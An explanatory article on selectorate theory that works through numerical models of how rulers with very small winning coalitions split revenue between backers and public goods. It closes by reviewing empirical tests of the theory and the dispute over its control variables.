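# Selectorate theory when the winning coalition shrinks to a handful

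## The theory and its terms

Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how rulers stay in power and how that affects what they do for everyone else. It uses two numbers, how many people have a say in choosing the ruler and how many of those people the ruler needs on his side. Where he needs only a few, the theory predicts that he will secure their loyalty with favours and spend little on the rest of the population. Its founders used it mostly to explain differences between democracies and autocracies, but its definitions also allow for a ruler who depends on five generals, or on one head of the palace guard.

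The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James D. Morrow, Randolph M. Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory. In an early version, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) treated the sizes of the selectorate and the winning coalition as the key features of a country's institutions, and used them to explain, among other things, why autocrats create mass political systems. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2002) presented a compact formal model, and the four published a book-length statement, *The Logic of Political Survival*, in 2003. Two of them are still extending the theory. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, adds the ruler's time in office to the theory and finds that the total benefits a ruler hands out fall the longer he stays.

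### The people and the money

The model needs four quantities.

- N is the number of residents.
- S is the size of the selectorate, the residents who have a formal or practical say in choosing the ruler. The ruler draws his supporters from this pool. Depending on the country, membership may turn on birth, wealth, sex, age or some special skill such as military rank.
- W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest number of selectorate members whose support keeps the ruler in power. Each member of the coalition is a backer.
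- R is the revenue the ruler has to divide in each round.

The 2003 book defines the winning coalition as the group whose support "endows the leadership with political power over the remainder of the selectorate" and over the residents who have no say. W is therefore the number of supporters a ruler needs. A ruler who keeps forty cronies on the payroll but would survive with any five of them has a W of five. Researchers can't read this number off a constitution, so they have to infer it from other features of a government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, do so with indicators from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article by the political scientists Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson, raises the more basic doubt that it may be unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition in autocracies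 where formal institutions are missing or do not matter.

Rulers in the model want first to hold office and then to control as much revenue as they can. A ruler gets nothing unless he is in office, where he gets a fixed value from being there plus whatever revenue he has not spent, called his discretionary resources. The theory requires only that he prefer to decide for himself how to use this money, so he need not be greedy. In a Harvard talk reproduced in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that a ruler may put the money into a Swiss bank account, a pet project or something civic-minded.

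The ruler can spend the rest of R on private or public goods. Private goods, such as cash, state monopolies, licence to take bribes and protection from the law, go only to his backers. Public goods reach everyone, backers included. They include goods that make people more productive, such as schools, roads and health care, and those known in the theory as "core" public goods, such as a free press, open government and freedom of assembly. The model combines both kinds of public goods into one quantity, so a ruler in it cannot build good hospitals while banning demonstrations. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, think this is a serious fault, because China and Vietnam have combined growth-promoting policy with repression for decades.

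The model also treats all members of the selectorate as alike. They have the same tastes, each counts equally towards the coalition, and every backer gets the same private payment. They differ only in affinity, which is how much a person likes or trusts a particular ruler, apart from any payment. Affinity can come from friendship, kinship or shared ideology. The model keeps it very small, so that it ranks people but never outweighs money. Gallagher and Hanson also object to the uniform tastes, because they think who is in the coalition matters at least as much as how many people are in it. Such differences might average out in a coalition of millions, but that is harder to believe of a coalition of three in which one member commands the army.

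### Why a small coalition favours private goods

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the choice between public and private goods with a ruler who has $1,000 to spend. If he spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets something worth $20. If he needs 10 backers, he can instead give each of them up to $100 in private goods, which they would prefer. If he needs 100 backers, the same money comes to only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good.

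The better choice for the ruler switches at 50 backers, where an equal share of the $1,000 is worth $20, the same as the public good. With fewer backers, the private payment is worth more to each of them, and the gap widens as their number falls. A single backer could receive up to $1,000 instead of a public good worth $20. The public good's value to everybody else doesn't affect the ruler's choice. In a country of a million people, the public good in this example is worth $20 million in total and costs $1,000, but a ruler with ten backers still does better by not buying it.

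The example simplifies the model in two ways. It has the ruler buy only one kind of good, whereas rulers in the formal model usually buy some of each and shift the mix as W changes. It also shows only the most the ruler could pay each backer, $100, while what he has to pay depends on what a rival can offer them.

### One round of the game

That rival is the challenger, who bids for the support of the ruler's backers. There is one in every round.

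The ruler moves first. He names the members of his coalition and announces an amount of public goods, x, and an amount of private goods, g, for each backer. If a unit of public goods costs p and he has W backers, he spends M = px + Wg and keeps R − M, where R is revenue. The challenger sees this offer, names his own coalition and makes a rival offer out of the same revenue. All members of the selectorate then choose between the two simultaneously. The winner carries out his offer and the round ends. The loser leaves the game for good, a new challenger appears, and another round begins. The game repeats indefinitely, and everyone values later rounds somewhat less than the present one.

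The ruler falls only if fewer than W members of his own coalition stay with him and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose the challenger. The challenger must therefore be able to form a new government as well as break up the old one. The authors compare this to a constructive vote of no confidence, the rule in some parliaments that members can dismiss a prime minister only by electing a successor. They suspect, but have not proved, that under a looser rule the ruler would take on more backers than he needs, so that a challenger would have to win over several of them at once.

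Under the rule as it stands, the ruler gains nothing from extra backers, so he keeps exactly W. A single defection therefore breaks his coalition. The challenger tries to recruit the backer who likes the ruler least, fills the other W − 1 places with outsiders, and promises to spend all of R on this new coalition. The ruler must make staying at least as good for that backer as leaving, and the model's equilibrium condition sets the two prospects equal. In equilibrium, the ruler always keeps that backer while spending less than R.

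### Why backers stay

A ruler who keeps some of the money for himself can still outbid a challenger who offers all of it, because of what would happen if the challenger won.

A challenger needs defectors to take power, but he does not need the same people afterwards. In the model, his affinities (whom he likes and trusts) become known only once he is in office, and he then rebuilds his coalition from the W people he ranks highest. A defector cannot know beforehand whether he will be one of them. Since every ranking is equally likely, his chance of a lasting place is W/S, and his chance of being dropped is 1 − W/S. (The introduction to the 2002 article mistakenly gives the risk of exclusion as W/S, but the equations and later text are correct.) The challenger cannot solve this problem with promises, because no promise he makes before taking power binds him later.

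A backer who thinks of changing sides must choose between one large payment now, followed by a gamble on keeping his place, and a smaller payment every round. He can count on the smaller payment because the ruler already knows who his friends are and has them around him. In selectorate theory, the resulting reluctance to defect is called the loyalty norm. It is strong when the winning coalition is small relative to the selectorate (a low W/S) and weak when it is relatively large. With 10 backers drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, a defector has a 1 per cent chance of keeping a place under the new ruler. With 10 drawn from 20, he has an even chance, so the current ruler must pay more to hold him.

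A backer's decision to defect also depends on how much he stands to lose. When W is small, most of his rewards are private, and he loses nearly all of them if he loses his place in the coalition. In a democracy he would lose much less, because he receives public goods whoever governs.

The ruler's certainty is partly an artefact of the model, in which rulers learn everyone's affinity at once. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita described a slower process in which people come and go and the ruler finds out whom he can rely on and throws out those he distrusts. If he replaces the backers he removes, W, the number of people he depends on, stays the same, and the change is a reshuffle. If he doesn't replace them, W falls, and the change is a contraction.

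### Where actual governments fall

In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) sort the familiar types of government by the size of the selectorate and the size of the winning coalition, roughly as follows.

| Type of government | W | S | Loyalty norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | large | large | weak |
| Autocracy with rigged elections, including the Soviet type of one-party state | small | large | strong |
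| Monarchy | small | small | weak |
| Military junta | small | small | weak |

In a democracy the winning coalition may be close to half of the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimate Bill Clinton's 1992 coalition at about 43 per cent of the electorate, or perhaps only the 38 per cent or so that he needed to beat George Bush. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could also vote, but Hussein relied on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen to stay in power. Their example of a small selectorate is from April 1199, when Richard I of England died and 197 barons and the pope had to choose among three candidates for the throne, so the size of the selectorate, S, was 198.

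A junta and a rigged-election autocracy can depend on the same number of backers and still put their rulers in very different positions. Suppose a ruler needs five backers. If they must come from a group of ten officers, each has an even chance of a lasting place under the next ruler, so all five are expensive to keep. If they could come from among ten million voters, that chance is one in two million, so the ruler can pay them far less and has less to fear from them. According to selectorate theory, this is why an autocrat, given the choice, would take universal suffrage and rig the elections. It also means that predicting how a ruling group of five will behave requires knowing how many people could replace them.

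The 2003 book applies the same reasoning to Afghanistan after the American intervention. Hamid Karzai's government needed the support of a few tribal leaders from a small pool. The book predicts that such a system will do little for public welfare, but that the ruler will still have to spend a good deal on rewards because the loyalty norm is weak.

Work on selectorate theory counts the selectorate (S) of a one-party state in two ways. The 2001 essay includes nearly every Soviet citizen, because almost anyone had some tiny chance of rising to prominence. The 2002 article includes only people with positions such as party membership. The difference hardly matters for a large party. A coalition of 100 is one in ten thousand of a party of a million and one in a million of a population of 100 million, so a defector's prospects are dismal either way. With a very small ruling group, the choice of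 count can be decisive. If only four people could plausibly serve as the ruler's right hand, S is four for practical purposes, however many people can vote.

### What a coalition of one means

The 2002 model has S + 2 actors in each round: the S members of the selectorate, the ruler and the challenger. The ruler is outside the selectorate and so outside the winning coalition. W therefore never includes him, although he is the one man people mean when they speak of one-man rule.

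A coalition of one (W = 1) therefore involves two people, a ruler and the one backer he needs to stay in power. The ruler falls in any round in which the backer goes over to the challenger, but whether somebody else could fill the backer's place depends on S. If a thousand people could do the job, the backer has a one in a thousand chance of keeping it under a new ruler. If he is the only person who could, W/S equals one, so he runs no risk of exclusion and the loyalty norm disappears.

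A ruler alone needs nobody, so his winning coalition is empty (W = 0). The authors' closest example is Leopold II of Belgium, who personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. They write that he relied there only on himself and his hired guns. But these were the Force Publique, which at its peak had just under 20,000 mostly African employees and 400 European officers, so the authors call his coalition minuscule rather than empty. A ruler alone would have to do without such people. The obvious way to try is automated enforcement, meaning policing, surveillance and armed force that machines carry out in place of people.

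The published models do not cover W = 0, a winning coalition with no members, and setting W to zero in them gives no useful answer. The ruler loses office only if fewer than W of his backers stay loyal, which is impossible when W is zero. The equilibrium condition concerns the backer whom the challenger has the best chance of winning over, and a ruler with no coalition has no such backer. The models therefore imply that a ruler alone can never fall, but only because their rule for removing him assumes that he has backers to lose.

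## Calculating what backers and the public receive as the coalition shrinks

A ruler with $1,000 and ten backers can pay them up to $100 each, but he has no reason to if they will stay for less. The least they will accept depends on what the challenger offers and how likely a defector is to benefit from it. Two versions of the selectorate model express this in formulas. In both, the public gets less as the coalition shrinks, but they differ on whether the remaining backers get more.

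### A model with a single round

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who is not one of the theory's four founders, teaches the simpler version in his University of Chicago lecture slides, *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*. This version has one public good, which a ruler provides either in full or not at all. The good costs p and is worth 1 to every citizen. Backers can also receive a private payment, worth its face value to them.

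As in the full game, the ruler and a challenger make competing offers from the same revenue R, and the ruler falls if he loses even one backer. If he falls, every member of the selectorate, including defectors, has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition.

Suppose the ruler spends a total of Δ. Without the public good, each backer gets Δ/W. With it, each gets a private payment of (Δ − p)/W plus the public good, worth 1. Buying the public good therefore reduces each backer's private payment by p/W and gives him a benefit worth 1, so the ruler buys it only if p < W. In the $1,000 example, the public good costs $1,000 and is worth $20 to each person. That is $50 for every dollar of benefit per person, so p is 50 and the ruler buys the public good only if he has more than 50 backers.

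The challenger's calculation is different because he can't say who will be in his coalition. If he puts all of R into private payments, each of W people will get R/W, but any one person has only a W/S chance of being among them, so the offer is worth R/S to each person. If he includes the public good, the offer is worth (R − p)/S + 1, which is more than R/S whenever p < S. When p lies between W and S, the challenger promises the public good and the ruler wins without promising it.

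To win, the ruler only has to match the value of the challenger's offer for each of his own backers. The least he can spend is

- W·R/S if p is above S, when neither man offers the public good
- W·(R − p)/S + W if p is between W and S, when only the challenger offers it
- W·(R − p)/S + p if p is below W, when both offer it.

If revenue is 10,000, the selectorate has 1,000 members and a public good costs 100, the challenger's best offer is worth 9,900/1,000 + 1, or 10.9, to each member of the selectorate.

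| W | Public good | Private payment to each backer | Ruler spends | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | yes | 9.9 | 5,050 | 4,950 |
| 100 | either way | 9.9 or 10.9 | 1,090 | 8,910 |
| 10 | no | 10.9 | 109 | 9,891 |
| 3 | no | 10.9 | 33 | 9,967 |
| 1 | no | 10.9 | 11 | 9,989 |

Public provision stops once W falls below 100, so everyone outside the coalition loses a benefit worth 1. Each backer still gets 10.9 in total however small the coalition becomes, because a smaller W lets the challenger promise each supporter more but makes any given person less likely to be one of them, and the two effects cancel. The ruler therefore keeps all the money saved.

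### The incumbency condition in the repeated game

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the same comparison in their 2002 article for a game that goes on indefinitely. Rearranged, their condition for the ruler to stay in office is

v(m,W) + a = (1 − δ)·v(R,W) + δ·[(W/S)·v(m,W) + (1 − W/S)·u(m,W)]

The unknown is m, the least the ruler can spend in each round and survive. The other terms are as follows.

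- v(m,W) is how well off a backer is when the ruler divides m between public and private goods in the way backers like best.
- v(R,W) is how well off he would be if a challenger spent the whole revenue in the same way.
- u(m,W) is how well off a person outside the coalition is, since he gets only the public goods that m pays for.
- δ is the discount factor, which measures patience. If δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next round counts for 90 per cent of the same benefit now.
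- a is the affinity for the ruler of the backer whom the challenger is trying to win over.

The left side is what a backer gets per round if he stays, including his affinity for the ruler. The right side is what he gets per round, on average, if he defects. He then receives the challenger's full offer for one round, which has weight 1 − δ, and the later rounds together have weight δ. In those later rounds he is a backer with probability W/S and an outsider otherwise. The new ruler also spends m in the later rounds, because he faces the same problem as his predecessor and strategies in the model depend only on the present state of the game.

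With δ at 0.9, the challenger's one big payment makes up only a tenth of a backer's calculation. Patient backers are therefore cheaper to keep than impatient ones. This result contrasts with much of the literature on cooperation, where patience helps.

The second condition is that the last unit of money the ruler spends must do a backer as much good whether it goes on public or private goods. One more unit of public goods costs p, and one more unit of private goods for every backer costs W. As the coalition shrinks, it becomes cheaper to give every backer another unit of private goods, while the price of public goods stays the same.

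Both conditions apply when W is no more than (S + 1)/2, roughly half the selectorate. Above that, the formulas change because the ruler only has to stop the challenger from gaining W supporters, not keep W supporters of their own.

### Solving it for a shrinking coalition

The article gives no specific formula for people's tastes, so a numerical example has to assume one. The example below, which is not from the article, assumes that a person who receives x in public goods and g in private goods has a welfare of √x + √g, so each extra unit of either good adds less welfare than the one before. It also assumes that affinity is small enough to ignore.

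Under that assumption the second condition becomes W√g = p√x. Public goods then take a share W/(W + p) of whatever the ruler spends, and an outsider's welfare is the same fraction, W/(W + p), of a backer's. A backer's own welfare is √(m(1/W + 1/p)). The challenger's offer has the same form with R in place of m, so the part in W and p cancels and leaves

√(m/R) = (1 − δ) / [1 − δW/S − δ(1 − W/S)·W/(W + p)]

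The table uses the same revenue, selectorate and price as before (R = 10,000, S = 1,000, p = 100), with δ at 0.9.

| W | Total spending, m | Ruler keeps | Spent on public goods | Private goods per backer | Backer's welfare | Outsider's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,265 | 6,735 | 2,721 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 392 | 9,608 | 196 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 121 | 9,879 | 11 | 11 | 3.6 | 0.33 |
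| 3 | 106 | 9,894 | 3 | 34 | 6.0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 102 | 9,898 | 1 | 101 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

Spending on public goods falls from 2,721 to 1 but never quite reaches zero, and it doesn't stop suddenly at W = 100 as it did in the one-round model. This is because the ruler can now buy public goods in any amount, and the square root makes the first small amount very valuable. The one-round model is better suited to a dam, which can't be scaled down gradually the way a vaccination programme can.

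The ruler makes most of his savings in the early cuts. Going from 500 backers to 100 saves him 2,873 per round, while going from ten to one saves him 19, or about 0.2 per cent of revenue. Once W is small compared with both S and p, the formula comes close to m = (1 − δ)²R, which does not depend on W. He then spends about 1 per cent of revenue on his coalition whether it has ten members or one, so each member receives more as the coalition shrinks. On these figures he would have little financial reason to cut the last few backers, although they might gain from removing each other.

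The 1 per cent figure follows from the assumptions and is not a prediction about real governments. With δ at 0.5 instead of 0.9, a single backer costs 2,527. If he valued money in proportion to its amount, so that 10,000 was a hundred times as good as 100 rather than ten times, he would cost about 1,000 even with δ at 0.9. The article's general result is that as W falls, total spending falls and public goods become smaller relative to private ones. The exact amounts depend on how backers value money and how patient they are, and nobody has measured either for the backers of an autocrat.

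Both models also treat revenue as fixed, which leaves out part of what the public loses. In an extension that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues summarise, the ruler sets the tax rate and citizens decide how hard to work. If he needs few backers, he sets the rate that raises the most money, even though it discourages work, and compensates or exempts those backers. If he needs many, he keeps the rate lower because a high one would hurt the people whose support he depends on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that in countries with poor tax collection, a ruler may find it more efficient to let his backers take what they want directly. An outsider in the bottom row of the table may then be paying for the backer's 101 directly, through bribes or a seized business.

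### Why the last few backers grow rich

As the coalition shrinks from a hundred backers to one, a backer still gets 10.9 in the one-round model, but his private goods rise from 2 to 101 in the repeated game. The models differ in what a defector can be sure of.

In the one-round model, a backer who defects may help the challenger into office and get no private payment. In the repeated game, the challenger names his coalition in advance and pays its members for one round, so only their places in later rounds are in doubt. That first payment grows as the coalition shrinks. A challenger who spends the whole revenue can give each member 50 in private goods if he has to win over 100 people, and 9,901 if he has to win over only one. To keep a backer, the ruler has to offer him enough over all the rounds together to make up for turning down the challenger's offer.

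The first payment could not have been certain in the one-round model. With no later rounds, a defector would then have nothing to lose, and the ruler would have to spend everything to keep him. The repeated-game formula gives the same result, since m equals R when δ is zero.

The repeated game is more believable on this point when the coalition is very small. A challenger who can't take power without the head of the palace guard has to make an offer to him in particular, and a one in a thousand chance of payment would be an absurd offer. It is less clear that he would get his money. The repeated game assumes that a new ruler always carries out his offer in the first round, although nothing he promised binds him afterwards. A backer who suspected that he would be cheated straight away would give less weight to the 9,901, and the ruler could keep him for less.

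The same doubt applies to the ruler's own promises. Both models assume that a ruler who survives the challenge pays what he has announced. Myerson (2019) points out that once a ruler has defeated his rivals, he may no longer need broad support and may be tempted to ignore the claims of those who helped him. If backers expect this, the regular income that keeps them loyal is worth less to them, so the ruler has to pay them more now.

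### Backers do worst in the middle

Outsiders lose at every step down the table. Backers' welfare falls from 6.3 in a coalition of 500 to a low of about 2.6 at around 50 members, then climbs to 10.1 for a single backer.

Shrinking the coalition affects backers in two ways. Each backer gets a larger share of the private goods because fewer people divide them. But a smaller coalition also strengthens the loyalty norm, so the ruler can spend less and still keep their support. As the coalition shrinks from 500 to 50, the cut in total spending outweighs the gain from larger shares. Below 50, the gain is greater because there is little spending left to cut.

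Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues plot a curve of the same shape, using a selectorate of 1,000, revenue of 100 and a public good that costs 50. They use it to explain why a king and his court can fall out. The king always prefers a smaller court because it saves him money. While the court is small, the courtiers also want to keep it small, to avoid sharing. If it grows beyond the turning point, they do better by letting in more people, because the king then has to work harder for their support.

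Below the turning point, a backer who is confident of keeping his own place gains when another backer loses his. In the illustration, a cut from ten backers to three triples what each survivor receives. *Coups* (2025), a recent extension of the theory, finds that coups are likely when a coalition is close to the size that gives its members the least. On the figures above, that would be several dozen backers. A coalition of three, with each member receiving 34, is much smaller, so any danger it poses to the ruler must have some other cause.

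### What one backer costs

All the figures so far assume a selectorate of 1,000. For a coalition of one, the size of the selectorate matters far more than anything else in the formula. The next table varies that size, keeping W at 1 and every other value as before.

| S | Chance that a new ruler keeps the defector | Total spending, m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 102 |
| 10 | 10% | 123 |
| 3 | 33% | 208 |
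| 2 | 50% | 336 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

If a thousand people could do the backer's job, keeping him costs the ruler about 1 per cent of revenue. If only one other person could do it, the cost is still only about 3 per cent. If no one else could, the backer takes all the revenue. The loyalty norm has disappeared, so the ruler can keep him only by matching the challenger's full offer in every round, which leaves the ruler in office but with no money to spend as he likes.

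S affects the backer only through his chance of keeping his place. That chance can take any value, so the formula also covers cases between a selectorate of two, where he costs 336, and a selectorate of one, where he costs 10,000. Suppose other people could do the job, but a new ruler would probably keep the man who knows it. If his chance of staying is 90 per cent, the formula gives about 2,800, and at 99 per cent it gives about 8,400. His price rises steeply only when he is close to irreplaceable. The assumption that he values money by its square root exaggerates this. If he valued money in proportion to its amount and public goods did not matter, he would cost about 1,000 with a thousand possible replacements and 1,800 with one, but still 10,000 with none.

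The one-round model has the same tendency. With W at 1 it gives 11 for a selectorate of 1,000, 3,333 for a selectorate of three and 5,000 for a selectorate of two. (One of the closing slides lists the ruler's surplus as falling when the selectorate grows, but the formulas in the same slides have it rising.)

When the numbers are this small, a ruler who needs more people can even spend less. Suppose the selectorate has two members and W is 2. That is more than (S + 1)/2, so the challenger needs both members, while the ruler can survive by keeping one. The article's formula for such cases gives spending of about 170, half of the 336 for a ruler who needs one person out of two, because the challenger has to divide his offer between both members. The result depends entirely on the rule that a challenger must assemble W supporters before he can take over. It would not hold if either member could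 bring the ruler down by walking out.

This makes the doubt raised in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, that nobody may know who belongs to an autocracy's selectorate, much more serious for tiny coalitions. If a ruler could choose his right-hand man from either 1,000 or 10,000 people, an observer doesn't need to know which, because the formula gives 102 either way. But an observer who can't tell whether there is one candidate or two also can't tell whether the man costs 3 per cent of the revenue or all of it.

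### A challenge to the public-goods result

Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that the theory's prediction about public goods depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that its core assumptions do not justify. They build simpler models on those assumptions and find no clear prediction that rulers of more inclusive governments will rely on public goods to stay in office. They think such rulers may be more likely to provide club goods, which benefit everyone in a group and nobody outside it.

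An endnote in the 2002 article shows how much can depend on a choice of this kind. Like most models of voting, the game assumes that people choose as if their choice matters, which it almost never does in an electorate of millions. A voter will get the public good if the candidate who promises it wins, however he votes. If he realises this, the promise gives him no reason to support anyone, whereas a benefit that depends on his support does. Two of the theory's founders later worked on the same problem in *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011), which shows that a party can win wide support by making rewards to groups of voters depend on how strongly each group backs it. Voters may then support a party whose policies they dislike, because their votes affect who gets the rewards as well as who wins.

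None of this weakens the theory much when the coalition is very small. A ruler with three backers keeps exactly three, so each of them decides whether he survives, as the theory assumes. He pays them privately because private goods for three people are cheap, while public goods cost the same whatever the coalition's size, and this reason doesn't depend on how they vote. With a single backer, there is no difference between a club good and a private good.

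The objection does affect the comparison between small and large coalitions. If a ruler with 500 backers would spend most of his money on benefits for those 500, outsiders have less to lose when the coalition shrinks, and the fall from 2,721 to 1 in the table is too steep. *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (2015) provides some experimental support for the original prediction. In its laboratory groups, leaders who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, and those who needed a small one were more likely to pay particular people. But a laboratory group is small enough for a member to think his vote counts, and the critics' argument gives reason to doubt that voters think so in a national election.

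### Mistakes to avoid with the formulas

The same event often changes both W and S, though it is easy to change only W in the calculation. Suppose a ruler cuts his coalition from three backers to one. If there are still a thousand people he could appoint, his spending falls from 106 to 102. If he has also shot or exiled all but two of the men who could do the job, S is now 2 and his spending rises to 336. A smaller selectorate also raises spending on larger coalitions. Ten backers cost 121 when drawn from a selectorate of 1,000 and 386 when drawn from a selectorate of 20.

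Public goods take a smaller share of spending as W falls, but the amount provided can still rise if revenue grows enough. Suppose a ruler goes from 100 backers to ten just as an oil discovery raises his revenue from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Public goods drop from 50 per cent of his spending to 9 per cent, yet the amount rises from 196 to about 1,100. Someone comparing public goods before and after might conclude that the smaller coalition had done no harm, but with the oil and the original 100 backers, the public would have received about 19,600.

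## Checking the predictions against data on real governments

To compare the models with real governments, researchers need a value of W for each country and year. They have to infer it, so most of the evidence relies on proxy scores. These scores distinguish democracies from autocracies fairly well but are much worse at distinguishing a coalition of thirty people from one of three.

### How researchers score the coalition

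The theory's founders built their first measure from Polity, a dataset that codes the political institutions of almost every state since 1800. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a government one point for each of these conditions that it meets:

- It is not a military or part-military government.
- Its chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- Its way of recruiting chief executives is more open than hereditary succession.
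- Stable political groups regularly compete for influence at national level.

Dividing the total by four gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The selectorate score is 0 if the country has no legislature, 0.5 if legislators inherit their seats or are appointed, and 1 if voters elect them. The founders call both measures "crude and primitive" and add that the steps between scores need not be equal.

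These scores don't come from counting people. India, Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, the Soviet Union of 1990 and the United States before Ulysses Grant's presidency all score 0.75, though their leaders are very unlikely to have needed similar numbers of backers. The founders defend India's score by arguing that local patrons there often deliver whole blocs of votes, so a prime minister has to satisfy the patrons more than the voters. That may be true, but the score wasn't based on a count of patrons.

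The index that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith introduced in 2022 is finer and takes thousands of distinct values. It uses ratings from V-Dem, which surveys experts on each country and combines their answers statistically. It has four components:

- x₁ is the autonomy of the body that monitors elections.
- x₂ is the autonomy of opposition parties.
- x₃ is the openness of politics to parties, so a higher value means fewer barriers.
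- x₄ is closed succession, entered with a minus sign. It is the largest of three ratings, for how far power passes by heredity, within the military or within a single party.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, give the formula. Each component is first put on a common scale by subtracting its average over all countries and years and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. If z₁ to z₄ are the results, then

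w = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / 4

W index = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w)

The second line rescales w to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0 therefore means that a government has the lowest w in the data, not that its ruler had no backers. Suppose w runs from −2 to 2, so that a government at −2 scores 0. If researchers then added a more closed government with a w of −3, the first government's score would rise to 0.2, although nothing about it had changed.

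### The original results

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, the theory's founders tested W against dozens of outcomes and reported strong support for it. For example, moving from the smallest coalition score to the largest was associated with nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy, less corruption and more political rights.

An earlier comparison had pointed the same way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that income per person grew by an average of 3.04 per cent a year under the 176 most democratic leaders since 1952 and by 1.78 per cent under the 179 most autocratic. At those rates, an income of $500 becomes about $2,235 after fifty years in the democracy and $1,208 in the autocracy. (The essay prints $4,480 for the democracy, twice what its own growth rate yields.)

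A gap of this kind can't show that coalition size is responsible, because democracies also have courts, newspapers and, usually, more money. The theory's founders therefore had to show that W still mattered among equally democratic and equally rich countries. This is difficult because W and the usual democracy score have a correlation of about 0.8.

### The error in the control variables

The standard method is a regression that includes both W and democracy and estimates the effect of each from the variation they do not share. The founders instead used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then put only the unpredicted part of the score, called the residual, into the main regression. They treated income the same way.

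Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this procedure defeats its purpose. The residual is uncorrelated with W, so the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy share. The estimate for W is the same as it would be if democracy had been left out, but it looks more precise than it is.

Each control variable contributes an error equal to the amount by which it rises with W, multiplied by its own effect on the outcome. In the regression for national savings, democracy rises by 1.01 with W and has an effect of −7.74, while the logarithm of income rises by 3.69 and has an effect of 6.24, so the total error is about 15.2. Subtracting this from the founders' estimate of 12.64 for W gives about −2.6, and the apparent large benefit of big coalitions disappears.

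The published article reports the overall count, and Clarke and Stone (2006), a longer draft with the same title, gives many of the estimates in full. The table shows the estimated effect of moving from the lowest W score to the highest. An estimate is "significant" if chance alone would be unlikely to produce one that large when the true effect is zero.

| Outcome | Original | Corrected | Status after correction |
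|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, years | +13.5 | +2.7 | significant |
| Illiteracy, percentage points | −36.4 | −12.6 | significant |
| Political rights, seven-point scale | +5.9 | +1.2 | significant |
| Income growth, points a year | +2.9 | −0.2 | not significant |
| Corruption score (higher is cleaner) | +4.9 | +0.7 | not significant |
| Black-market activity | −3.9 | −3.1 | not significant |
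| Government spending, % of GDP | +2.3 | −4.5 | significant, wrong direction |

Of the 70 coefficients that Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 lost their significance and five became significant in the wrong direction. The other 37 still supported the theory, though often much more weakly. The faulty method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The 70 coefficients are also not all separate tests, because many outcomes appear twice, once with W and once with W/S, and those two measures have a correlation of 0.99. With W and W/S so closely correlated, the data can't show whether a ruler's spending depends on how many backers he has or on how easily he can replace them.

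The predictions about health and education held up best. In the draft, three of four education measures and seven of ten health measures remained significant, but none of the three measures of private goods did. These were corruption, black markets and construction, which the theory's founders included because building contracts are a convenient way to pay off friends. The effect on corruption almost vanished, while the effects on black markets and construction shrank only moderately but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data therefore don't settle whether small coalitions encourage black markets.

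### The reply

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted that they had handled the control variables wrongly. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy that are not part of W, the measure of coalition size. Coalition size was significant in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation between countries than the other aspects of democracy.

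The two sides now agreed about the statistical method but disagreed about what to hold constant. Clarke and Stone used the whole democracy score, part of which comes from the same Polity variables as W. The founders removed that overlap. They also regard a free press and civil liberties as results of a large coalition. If they are right, a regression that holds those things constant misses some of W's effect. That would be like testing whether rain makes roads dangerous while comparing only roads that are equally wet. But this argument supports a different set of controls, or none, and doesn't justify using the residuals.

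Clarke and Stone also tried to avoid the crude scores by using the political scientist G. Bingham Powell's figures for 20 democracies, which give the share of the electorate that voted for the parties in government. Ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and only two supported it. These results are less damaging than they sound, because Powell's figures count everyone who voted for the governing parties, including people whose votes those parties did not need. The figures also come only from democracies, so they cannot test what the theory predicts about a ruler with a few cronies.

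Governments that score as having larger coalitions still tend to provide better health and education, but for outcomes such as life expectancy the margin is several times smaller than the theory's founders first reported. Whether this difference can be attributed to W depends on which other features of democracy one counts as separate from it.

The V-Dem index does not settle this. To test it, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared it with eight widely used indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. This comparison can show which score tracks the outcomes most closely, but an index may do well because it shares something with the outcomes. V-Dem's experts also rate freedoms and policies, and an expert who thinks badly of a government may give it low ratings on both the index and the outcomes. Some "core" public goods overlap with the index almost by definition, since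 a government that lets opposition parties run themselves has already granted much freedom of assembly. Infant deaths and the number of doctors are safer outcomes to use.

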